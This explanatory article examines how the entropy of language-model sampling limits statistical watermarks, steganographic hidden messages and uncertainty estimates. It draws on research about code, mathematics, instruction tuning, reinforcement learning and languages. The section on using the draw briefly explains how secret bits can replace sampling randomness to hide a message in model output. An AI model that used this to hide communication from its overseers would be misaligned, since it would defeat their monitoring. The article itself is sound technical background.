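# How the entropy of language model output affects watermarks, hidden messages and uncertainty estimates

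## Sampling, tokens and entropy

A large language model produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or symbols. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute the next set of probabilities. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is very low after "The capital of France is" and much higher after "My favourite film is", which many different tokens could plausibly follow.

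Three techniques rely on this choice of tokens. Statistical watermarks mark a text as machine-written, steganography hides a secret message in ordinary-looking text, and some methods estimate how uncertain a model's answer is by sampling several answers to the same question. Predictable text leaves less choice for each technique to use. How much less depends on which measure of choice is relevant to the technique, and the usual measures can give very different values for the same text.

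### From scores to a draw

The raw output of the model at each step is a list of scores, called logits, one for each token. The list is long: Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, give a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

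p_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Here u_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities at T = 1 to the power 1/T. If one token is 99 times as likely as another at T = 1, it is 9,801 times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 10 times as likely at T = 2. Lowering the temperature therefore sharpens the distribution, and raising it flattens it. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 and sampling becomes deterministic, which is called greedy decoding.

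Many samplers also cut off the tail of the distribution. Softmax never assigns a probability of zero, so tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each keep a small probability, and these add up. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, to fix this. The sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. It then divides each kept probability by the set's total, so that they sum to one, and draws a token. The set usually holds between one and a thousand tokens, depending on the context. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps the same number of tokens in every context.

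Holtzman and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, about 74% of the passages got stuck in a repeating loop. Sampling from the full distribution reduced this to 0.2% but produced incoherent text. Top-p sampling at p = 0.95 had a loop rate of 0.4%, close to the 0.3% of human text, and scored best on a test that combined human judgement with statistical similarity to human writing. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, later gave a theoretical reason why such cut-offs work. They proved that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model only approximates.

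A cut-off also reduces the choice of tokens. If two tokens have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the first, so the step is no longer random.

Users of some recent commercial models can no longer change the sampling settings much. Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, if developers set them at all, and does not accept a top-k setting, according to the page *Claude Fable 5* in Amazon's cloud documentation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings. Users of these models therefore cannot raise the temperature to get more entropy, as an experiment might.

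The three techniques use the random draw of tokens differently. A watermark makes the random numbers or the token probabilities depend on a secret key, and someone with the key can later test whether the chosen tokens fit it. A hidden message replaces the randomness with secret bits, which a receiver with the same model and key can recover from the tokens. An uncertainty estimate samples several answers without changing the draw and measures how much they differ in wording or, for semantic entropy, in meaning. Blopig's August 2026 explainer, *Claude now watermarks its text*, describes the randomness of the draw as the watermark's entire raw material, and the same is true of hidden messages and uncertainty estimates.

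### Four measures of choice

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it had before it appeared. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a certain token has 0. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that the draw could produce:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The formula comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon required a measure of choice to vary continuously with the probabilities and to grow with the number of options when all are equally likely. He also required that, when a choice is split into two successive steps, its value equal the sum of the values for each step, weighted by the probability of reaching that step. Only this formula meets all three requirements, up to a constant factor that sets the unit. H is zero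 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when n outcomes are equally likely. For the vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B the maximum is 16.6 bits, far more than sensible text requires.

Min-entropy depends on the likeliest token alone:

H_min = −log₂ (max p_i)

The glossary entry *min-entropy* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes min-entropy as a worst-case measure of unpredictability and a lower bound on Shannon entropy. It is a lower bound because min-entropy is the smallest surprisal of any token, while Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. An observer who always guesses the most likely token is right with probability 2^(−H_min).

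The collision probability is the chance that two independent draws from the same distribution give the same token:

C = Σ p_i²

It rises as choice shrinks, so 1 − C, the chance that the two draws differ, is easier to compare with the other measures.

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit and the collision probability is 0.5. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the likely token has a surprisal of 0.0145 bit and the unlikely one 6.64 bits, so the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.081 bit. The collision probability is then 0.99² + 0.01², or about 0.980.

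| Measure | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy H | 1 bit | 0.081 bit | 12-fold |
| Min-entropy H_min | 1 bit | 0.0145 bit | 69-fold |
| Collision probability C | 0.5 | 0.980 | (rises) |
| Chance that two draws differ, 1 − C | 0.5 | 0.0198 | 25-fold |

The second distribution leaves less choice: its Shannon entropy is about 12 times lower, and its min-entropy about 69 times lower. The two ratios differ because of the rare token. It turns up about once in a hundred draws, but its surprisal is so large that it supplies more than four-fifths of the Shannon entropy, whereas min-entropy does not include that surprisal.

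The same pattern holds whenever the unlikely token has a small probability ε. Min-entropy is then about 1.44ε and 1 − C is about 2ε, so both shrink in proportion to ε. Entropy is about ε log₂(1/ε) + 1.44ε, which shrinks more slowly because the logarithm grows as ε falls. Between the two distributions in the table, a technique whose strength followed 1 − C would weaken by a factor of 25, while one whose strength followed entropy would weaken by a factor of 12.

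Distributions with the same entropy can also differ in min-entropy and collision probability, so a technique may not work equally well on them. If 64 tokens are equally likely, the entropy and min-entropy are both 6 bits and the collision probability is 0.016. If one token has probability 0.5 and the other half is spread evenly over 1,024 other tokens, the entropy is still exactly 6 bits, but the min-entropy is 1 bit and the collision probability is 0.25. The average entropy of a kind of text is therefore only a useful first indication of how much room a technique has.

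### Bits per token, per character and per sentence

Some papers use the natural logarithm instead of log₂ and report entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The choice of unit causes fewer problems than the choice of what to divide the entropy by.

Shannon showed that the entropy of two successive events is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. The entropy of a whole sentence is therefore the sum of the average entropies at each token. Entropy per sentence is a total, while entropy per token and entropy per character are rates. A program of 1,000 tokens at 0.1 bits each contains 100 bits of entropy, the same as a 50-token paragraph at 2 bits each. A technique that can use entropy from the whole text may work on the program, but one that needs a certain amount within a few lines will not.

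Entropy rates also depend on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Scheibner and colleagues report that OLMo 2's tokens average 4.79 characters on a large collection of English web pages and 3.93 on poetry. At 3 bits of entropy per token, the web pages would have 0.63 bits per character and the poetry would have 0.76.

Tokenizers change between versions of the same product, too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the new tokenizer could turn the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. At the upper end, the same passage with the same total entropy would have 26% less entropy per token. Per-token figures are safe to compare within one model and one language. Differences in fertility, the number of tokens a tokenizer needs for a given amount of text, complicate comparisons across languages.

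Entropy can also vary widely within a text, which a per-token average doesn't show. Scheibner and colleagues found that the entropies of single steps in web pages have a peak near zero, which grows as the model has more preceding text. Some tokens become almost certain while others stay uncertain. The measures in the table respond differently to near-certain steps, so the distribution of entropies matters as well as their mean.

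### Model output, human text and word counts

Researchers use the word "entropy" for at least three different quantities, and only one of them describes the draw.

The entropy of a model's own output is the average of H, the entropy of the next-token distribution, over the steps of texts that the model writes with the temperature and cut-off in use. It equals the average surprisal of the sampled tokens if surprisal is computed from the same distribution the tokens were sampled from.

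The second quantity is the model's surprisal on human text, which a researcher measures by giving the model something a person wrote and recording the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The average surprisal is an upper bound on the entropy of the human text, because wrong probabilities can only raise it. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy of the model's output. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the model gives one of them probability 0.99 while human writers use it 90% of the time. The model's entropy there is 0.081 bit, but its average surprisal is 0.68 bit. If the model instead gives probability 0.9 to a token that people always use, its entropy is 0.47 bit and its average surprisal is 0.15 bit.

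Both cases occur in real models. Holtzman and colleagues reported perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. For GPT-2 Large it was 12.4 on human text and 22.7 on text sampled from the full distribution, or roughly 3.6 and 4.5 bits per token, so the model's output had more entropy than its surprisal on human text would suggest. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.5, about 0.6 bits per token, even though greedy decoding has zero entropy because it involves no random draw. Its surprisal was above zero because the researchers scored it with the full distribution, which is sensible for studying text quality but misleading for estimating how much room there is for a watermark.

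At least one newer model shows the opposite pattern. Scheibner and colleagues computed entropy and surprisal at the same positions in human texts for four models. With long contexts, the two agreed closely for OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained themselves. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, entropy was systematically lower than surprisal, although its surprisal was similar to that of the other models. Judging Qwen3's freedom of choice from its surprisal would therefore overestimate it. The comparison covers only human text, and the results may differ when a model continues its own text.

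The third quantity is the entropy of letter or word frequencies in a corpus, which ignores context. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) measured how much context lowers the entropy. Letter frequencies alone, with the space counted as a letter, gave 4.03 bits per letter. Shannon then had a person guess the next letter of a passage after seeing the previous 100. The first guess was right 80 times out of 100, which put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. For words, the frequency formula in the same paper gives about 9.7 bits per word (the printed value, 11.82, is a miscalculation). These frequency figures are of little use for estimating a sampler's next-token entropy. For example, a model reciting a memorised poem uses a varied vocabulary, but its next-token entropy is close to zero.

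The entropy of a commercial model's next-token distribution is hard to calculate because outsiders see only part of the distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) used the 20 most likely tokens, the most that OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed, and treated all the others as a single token. This makes the calculated entropy too low. If the hidden tokens hold 5% of the probability, spread evenly over 1,000 of them, the estimate is about half a bit too low.

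The missing tail hardly matters in their simplest test, in which they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flip a coin. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but the model's answer had about 0.0002 bits. Adding the word "fair" to the request raised the entropy only to 0.008 bits. All ten answers were heads.

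## Entropy in code, mathematics and prose

Code and worked mathematics contain long runs of tokens where a language model has almost no choice, broken by a few points where the text could continue in several ways. Ordinary prose usually leaves more choice. The difference is hard to quantify because researchers use different units, temperatures and cut-offs. Nearly all the measurements come from open models, where researchers can see the whole next-token distribution.

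### Genres of English

Scheibner and colleagues made the broadest comparison of English genres. They ran four models over nine collections of human writing: web pages, BBC news, two versions of Wikipedia, stories, summaries of stories, analyses of stories, and two sets of poems. They converted the results to bits per character so that different tokenizers would not distort the comparison.

With OLMo 2 1B, surprisal per character was significantly higher on a large collection of poems than on web pages or Wikipedia. Beyond a certain length, more preceding text hardly lowered surprisal on the poems. On web pages, surprisal was within Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter after 100 characters and was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. About half of the fall in average entropy on web pages came from a growing share of nearly certain tokens, and the other half came from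 a slight decline in the entropy of the remaining tokens.

It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the genres themselves. The researchers point out that a genre may look unpredictable because of how it relates to a model's training data. The texts were also written by people, and a model's own poems could well be more predictable than Tennyson's.

### Choices in a short program

Programmers knew that code was predictable long before large language models. In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle and colleagues showed that simple models of word sequences predict source code better than they predict English. A short function shows why. Suppose a user asks for Python code that counts the prices above a limit and adds them up:

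```python
def summarise(prices, limit):
    # Count and add up the prices above the limit.
    count = 0
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > limit:
            count += 1
            total += p
    return count, total
```

| Part of the function | Choice left to the model |
|---|---|
| The six names at their first use | Many plausible names |
| The same names at later uses | Almost none, since a different name would break the program |
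| The comment | Its wording, and whether to include one |
| The first statement of the body | A loop, or a shorter solution with Python's built-in `sum` |
| `count = 0` and `total = 0` | Either order works |
| Brackets, colons, `in`, line breaks, indentation | Almost none |

Names appear 14 times in the code, but the model chooses only six of them freely. If it picked each new name from eight equally likely candidates, each choice would have 3 bits of entropy, for a total of 18 bits. The other eight occurrences would add almost nothing. Real candidates are not equally likely, so the actual total would depend on the model. The comment is prose, so the model can word it as freely as other prose.

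Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, found a similar pattern in StarCoder, an open model for code from 2023. They had it solve HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and sorted the generated tokens by type. They then kept only the tokens whose entropy exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold, names grew from 26% to 63% of the remaining tokens, and keywords such as `if` and `return` grew from 12% to 20%, while line breaks and indentation fell towards zero. The programs carried a watermark, which may have shifted these shares a little, but names still came first, followed by the keywords that set the program's logic, as the example above would suggest.

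Programs like these are also short. The human-written solutions in the three Python test sets that Lee and colleagues used average 57 tokens. At half a bit per token, a program of that length would contain less than 30 bits of entropy.

Sampling more freely adds entropy but also makes generated programs fail more often. Without a watermark, StarCoder solved 33.4% of the HumanEval problems on an average attempt at temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.95, but 18.3% at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Much of the added variety therefore consisted of mistakes.

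### Worked mathematics and its few open points

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy in the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering mathematics problems. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3 8B at temperature 1 on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million tokens.

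The entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the tokens (50.64%) and above 0.672 at only 20%. The paper's formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, which is usual in machine-learning code, these thresholds are 0.014 and 0.97 bits. With only two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.014 bits means that the likelier one has a probability of about 99.87%.

These two thresholds show how uneven the distribution is. The lower half of the tokens contributes at most 0.5064 × 0.01, or 0.005, to the average entropy, while the top fifth contributes at least 0.2 × 0.672, or 0.134. Whatever the entropy of the tokens in between, the lower half must account for less than 4% of the total and the top fifth for at least about 40%. The top fifth's share is probably much larger, because 40% would require every token in the middle group to have entropy equal to the upper threshold.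 A typical token therefore has far less entropy than the average.

The tokens with the highest average entropy tend to be words that can send the reasoning in a different direction, so Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens. They include "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", as well as "suppose" and "define", which introduce assumptions and definitions. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas have the lowest average entropy.

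To test this, they used one temperature at the forks, the positions with entropy above 0.672, and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt the AIME score much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, where high temperatures could turn the output into nonsense.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. It scored 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6% when they used all tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the same change raised the average over six mathematics tests only slightly, from 53.7% to 54.2%. Training the smaller model on only the other 80% of tokens made it substantially worse.

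The exact percentages apply to one model on one competition, but the uneven shape is more general. Scheibner and colleagues saw the peak of nearly certain tokens in web pages and also in their other collections of human writing, with every model they tried.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow requests, and this usually narrows its choices. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect with what they call the branching factor:

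B = 2^H̄

Here H̄ is the average entropy per token in bits. The branching factor B is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, so when B = 4, the next token is as uncertain, on average, as a fair pick among four tokens. Halving B lowers H̄ by one bit.

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at temperature 1, with top-p sampling at 0.9. The tasks included exam questions, news writing and stories. Tuned models generally had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base versions, or 1 to 2.3 fewer bits per token. The gap was widest at the start of the output, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2.

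The table converts some of the published branching factors into bits. The bit values slightly overestimate average entropy because the researchers averaged B over prompts before reporting it.

| Comparison by Yang and colleagues | Branching factor | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Start of output, example of a very large drop | 12 → 1.2 | 3.58 → 0.26 |
| Stories, after training on example answers | 4.05 → 2.35 | 2.02 → 1.23 |
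| Stories, after further training on preferences | 2.35 → 2.17 | 1.23 → 1.12 |
| Science questions, Llama 3 70B, base → tuned | 1.31 → 1.28 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
| Science questions, Llama 3.1 8B, base → tuned | 1.35 → 1.31 | 0.43 → 0.39 |

The last two rows come from step-by-step answers to science, engineering and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6, again with top-p at 0.9. The base models' entropy was already low at these settings, and instruction tuning lowered it by only about 0.03 to 0.04 bits. The effect of tuning therefore depends heavily on the task and the sampler. A factor of two to five is a realistic estimate for the main experiments but a very poor one for these two rows.

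The loss of choice also shows in how models respond to sampling settings. Moving from temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 to temperature 1 with no cut-off reduced the base Llama 3 70B's score on these science questions from 78.0% to 63.5%, and the tuned version's from 78.5% to 75.9%. Yang and colleagues conclude that such changes have little effect on tuned models, with typical losses under 10%, but in their own results the tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.0% to 50.5%, a relative loss of about 20%.

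The training stage that narrows output most differs between two sizes of OLMo 2. In the 7B version, training on example answers lowered the branching factor for stories by 42.3%, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, the reductions were 14.9% for the examples and 25.6% for the preferences. The training recipe evidently matters, so there is no standard reduction that applies to all instruction-tuned models.

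Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model onto predictable paths that the base model already contains. To test this, they generated text with a base model and took a word from a small tuned model whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these insertions came early in the text, and the branching factor then fell quickly. This fits their hypothesis but doesn't rule out that tuning also changes the later distributions.

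Instruction tuning also lowers entropy in code. Lee and colleagues used an entropy threshold to separate tokens where the model had several plausible options from tokens where it had little choice. They tried thresholds from 0.3 to 1.2 for StarCoder, but the instruction-tuned version had so much less entropy that they tried 0.01 to 0.2 for it instead.

Tuning also makes a model worse at predicting human writing. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions from three model families and found that tuning lowered the entropy of the output and raised the surprisal on human text. In the largest models, entropy ended up below surprisal. That may be why Qwen3 8B, which was also tuned, showed the same gap on human text in the study by Scheibner and colleagues. However, they describe Llama 3.2 1B as a tuned model too, and it had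 no such gap.

### Reinforcement learning

Many reasoning models go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. This often drastically reduces the entropy of the model's output, a problem known as entropy collapse.

A common algorithm, GRPO, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all the answers to the same question and dividing by their standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. Tokens that were already likely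 tend to appear in most of the correct answers, so they gain probability most often. As they do, entropy falls and the next round of answers is less varied.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the collapse. According to the paper, entropy also depends on the variety of the training data, the use of answers from an earlier version of the model, and the clipping threshold. Clipping limits how far one round of training pushes a token's probability, which holds back rare tokens much more than likely ones. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1.

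Entropy typically drops early in training and then keeps declining towards zero, according to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), which cites 2025 work by Cui and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the first version of a search agent, whose entropy fell 63% over 250 training steps, from about 0.188 to 0.070. The agent stopped exploring alternatives. The guide also describes the opposite failure, in which entropy rises sharply and the output becomes incoherent.

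Reinforcement learning doesn't always make entropy collapse. In one run, Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 14B base model with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the upper clipping limit to 28% so that the probability of rare tokens can increase more. Tokens that had high entropy in the base model tended to gain even more, while low-entropy tokens hardly changed. After 1,360 steps, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as for the base model, compared with 20% expected by chance.

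Reinforcement learning can raise or lower a model's entropy, depending on the algorithm and even on one of its settings. Knowing only that a model was trained this way is therefore not enough to predict its entropy.

### Drift over long texts

Entropy also changes as a text grows, and two careful studies seem to disagree about the direction.

Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models' output rises as they generate more text. They tested models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems. They gave each model 128 tokens of human text, had it continue for up to 1,024 tokens at temperature 1, and averaged over 5,000 continuations at each step. The entropy of the models' output climbed well above their surprisal on human text, which stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on.

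The likely cause is a build-up of errors. Now and then the sampler picks a rare token that the model barely encountered in training. That token becomes part of the context, the model is less sure how to continue, and further odd tokens become more likely. In a simplified version of this process, the chance of picking a token that appeared only once in training is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly token frequencies fall off from common to rare. Cao and colleagues measured α at about 1.11 for the stories and 1.5 for the code. Ten times more data would then reduce the chance by only 21% for stories, but by 54% for code.

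The models roughly followed this prediction. In the newer families, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the excess entropy by a factor of about 2.2 on code but only 1.3 on the two kinds of prose. Larger models therefore drift less when writing code, but only slightly less when writing stories. The link to α is tentative because it rests on only three datasets.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend. In most of their tasks, the branching factor fell as the output grew, for both base and tuned models. It even fell when the prompt was a string of random characters, so the trend does not depend on meaningful content. When they replaced the preceding text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again as the model continued.

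The sampler probably explains most of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues drew from the full distribution, while Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which removes most of the rare tokens that could disrupt a text. The jump in entropy after random tokens supports this explanation, since it shows that unexpected context raises entropy. Both studies included base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, so different model families cannot fully explain the disagreement, though the prompts and tasks did differ.

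Cut-offs and instruction tuning both stop the drift by making the output less varied. Cao and colleagues proved that a model could in theory correct its entropy without predicting human text any worse, provided another model could accurately forecast the entropy of each possible continuation. Their procedure requires far too much computation to use.

The later parts of any output are more predictable, so Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary tuned models at equal output lengths on exam questions. The reasoning models had the lower branching factor at every length, including the very beginning, which means that length alone does not explain why long reasoning is more predictable.

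### Figures that measure something else

Several published "entropies" look comparable with these results but are not.

*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) reports token entropies for a large collection of legal and government documents, with averages from 6.19 bits for the US Code of Federal Regulations to 7.87 bits for patents. These figures reflect how varied the tokens within a document are, regardless of context, and Bommarito and colleagues compare them with estimates based on word frequencies. Even the lowest average is far above the 3.58 bits in the example of a base model starting a text. Document length also affects the figures. Half of the federal regulation documents have 206 tokens or fewer, and a text of 206 tokens cannot exceed log₂ 206, or about 7.7 bits, even if it never repeats a token.

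The entropy estimates in *Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) look too low. Scharringhausen had 18 models write essays on subjects such as countries, mammals and apple varieties, counted which symbols followed contexts of up to six symbols, and extrapolated to an unlimited context. The study reported 0.618 bits per word for the models at temperatures up to 1, compared with 0.716 for written American English and 1.255 for speech.

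Models may write more predictably than people, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Scharringhausen acknowledges that the texts are too short for the longer contexts. When a context occurs only once, its continuation looks fully predictable, which lowers the entropy estimate. At temperature 1.5 the extrapolation gave negative entropies, which are impossible. Changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 had almost no effect on the estimates, although temperature directly changes the distribution that the sampler uses.

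The unit of the paper's figure for written English, 0.716, is also doubtful. Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 bits per letter comes to about 3.3 bits for an average-length word and its space, almost five times that figure. The paper's sample-size calculation assumes an alphabet of about 45 characters, and 0.716 would be plausible in bits per character.

File compression gives yet another ranking. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026), the program zstd compressed code to about 3 bits per character, web text to 4.6 and school mathematics problems to 5.5. Mathematics was the least compressible of the three, even though half of the tokens in Qwen3's worked solutions were almost certain. A general-purpose compressor has no built-in information about English or arithmetic, so it must rely on repetition within the text itself. It finds little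 in short texts, and these samples averaged 100 characters at most. Elsewhere in the paper, zstd compressed text from the same web collection to 2.60 bits per character, presumably because it worked on longer blocks.

Erdogan and colleagues also show that frequency-based entropy can rise while entropy in context falls. They trained tokenizers on increasing amounts of English and applied each to the same test text of ten million characters. With one common type of tokenizer, the entropy of the token frequencies rose from about 7 to 10.5 bits. The entropy given the previous three or four tokens fell from about 1 bit to nearly zero, partly because many such sequences are too rare in the test text to appear with more than one continuation.

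## Entropy across languages

Languages differ in entropy per word, per character and per token, but much of the difference comes from the size of these units. A Chinese character carries more of a sentence than an English letter does, and a long Finnish word carries more than a short English one. The remaining differences are harder to explain because several causes can act at once:

| Possible cause | How it could affect entropy |
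|---|---|
| Synonyms | More words fit the same meaning |
| Inflection | Each word has more forms, although grammar often dictates which one to use |
| Word order | The same words can form a sentence in more ways |
| Script | A character may stand for a sound or for a whole word |
| Tokenizer | The same sentence takes fewer or more tokens |
| Training data | A model predicts a language less well if it has seen little of it |

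Nearly all the evidence comes from human writing, so it does not directly measure the entropy of a model's own output.

### Fertility and the size of a token

Higher fertility, meaning more tokens per sentence or per character, spreads the same total entropy over more tokens. Suppose a model's choices in writing a sentence total 40 bits of entropy. The average is 2 bits per token if the tokenizer splits the sentence into 20 tokens, but only 1 bit per token if it splits the sentence into 40.

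If an English sentence takes 20 tokens and its Hindi translation takes 40, and each sentence has 40 bits of entropy in total, the English has 2 bits per token and the Hindi has 1. Splitting words into more pieces mostly adds tokens that are nearly certain, because the rest of a word is often predictable from its first piece. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, word endings were among the tokens with the lowest average entropy.

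Fertility varies a lot between tokenizers. Erdogan and colleagues counted tokens per character in eight languages, using OpenAI's tokenizers from GPT-2 to GPT-5. For German, English, Spanish and French, the counts were close to those of a tokenizer built for more than 100 languages. For Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, most of the OpenAI tokenizers needed several times as many tokens per character as the multilingual tokenizer, though the newest one, o200k_base, came much closer to it. Changing only the tokenizer could therefore raise the entropy per token of Hindi text several-fold.

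Entropies based on token frequencies can move in the opposite direction. Bommarito and colleagues found higher entropy for documents in languages their tokenizer was not designed for, which they attribute to the extra tokens those documents need.

Entropy per character, like entropy per token, is hard to compare across languages. *A large quantitative analysis of written language* (Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer, 2023) estimated entropy for UN documents in the organization's six official languages. Chinese had 3.03 bits per character, while the other five had between 0.89 and 1.51. Per word, Chinese was in the middle, with 5.51 bits in a range from 4.27 to 6.25.

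Roughly converting entropy per character to entropy per token gives a third ranking. *The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B uses 0.750 tokens per Chinese character and 0.221 per English character. The English rate is about 4.5 characters per token, close to the 4.46 that Scheibner and colleagues measured for Qwen3 8B on English Wikipedia. At these rates, the UN documents would have about 4.0 bits per token in Chinese and between 4.0 and 6.8 in English. Chinese would therefore have at least twice the entropy of English per character, but no more than English per token.

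The safest way to compare languages is to add up the bits for each sentence in translations of the same text. Even this total depends slightly on the tokenizer. A model can usually produce the same string from several token sequences, but researchers normally score only the standard one. This overstates the string's surprisal by leaving out the probability of the others. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) estimated the error by sampling 30 tokenizations of each text. The relative error tended to be larger for languages with little training data, such as Basque and Urdu, and for non-Latin scripts, such as those of Urdu and Chinese.

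### Entropy per word and per syllable

Linguists compared the entropy of languages long before large language models. Montemurro and Zanette (2011), in *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, analysed 7,077 texts in eight languages from six unrelated groups. They estimated the entropy of each text with a method derived from file compression, then shuffled its words and estimated the entropy again. Shuffling keeps the word frequencies but removes the information that preceding words give about the next one. The table gives the average entropies for five of the languages, in bits per word.

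| Language | Shuffled | Original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 10.4 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| German | 9.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| English | 9.1 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Chinese | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Old Egyptian | 6.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

The entropy of the original texts varied widely between languages, but the reduction due to word order was always between 3.0 and 3.6 bits. Most of the variation therefore comes from word frequencies. Montemurro and Zanette point to inflection, which gives languages like Finnish many forms of each word, such as *talossa* ("in the house") and *talosta* ("out of the house"). English repeats "house" and adds common words like "in", while Finnish uses separate, rarer words, so its word frequencies are more evenly spread.

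*The Entropy of Words* (Bentz, Alikaniotis and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in a much larger sample. It used the first 50,000 words of 1,499 Bible texts in 1,115 languages, which keeps the content roughly constant. Entropy based on word frequencies averaged 9.14 bits per word (standard deviation 1.12). A second estimate took context into account by measuring, at each position, how long a stretch of the following words had appeared earlier in the text. Longer repeats mean more predictable text. This estimate averaged 5.97 bits (standard deviation 0.91). The difference between the two entropies averaged 3.17 bits and varied much less (standard deviation 0.36).

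The two entropies were so closely related that one predicts the other:

h ≈ 0.78 H₁ − 1.12

Here H₁ is the entropy from word frequencies and h is the entropy given the preceding text, both in bits per word. The reduction due to context, H₁ − h, grows by 0.22 bits for each extra bit of H₁, so it is not quite constant.

Tok Pisin and Bislama, two creole languages, and Sango, a language of Central Africa, had some of the lowest frequency-based entropies, at around 6.7 bits. Greenlandic Inuktitut and Ancient Hebrew were near the top, with about 13 bits. Bentz and colleagues think complex word formation is the most likely reason for the high values they found in the Andes.

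These figures are still per word, and words have the same problem as tokens. A language that expresses "in the house" as one word has more entropy per word but uses fewer words. Neither study shows that writers have more choice per sentence in Finnish than in English.

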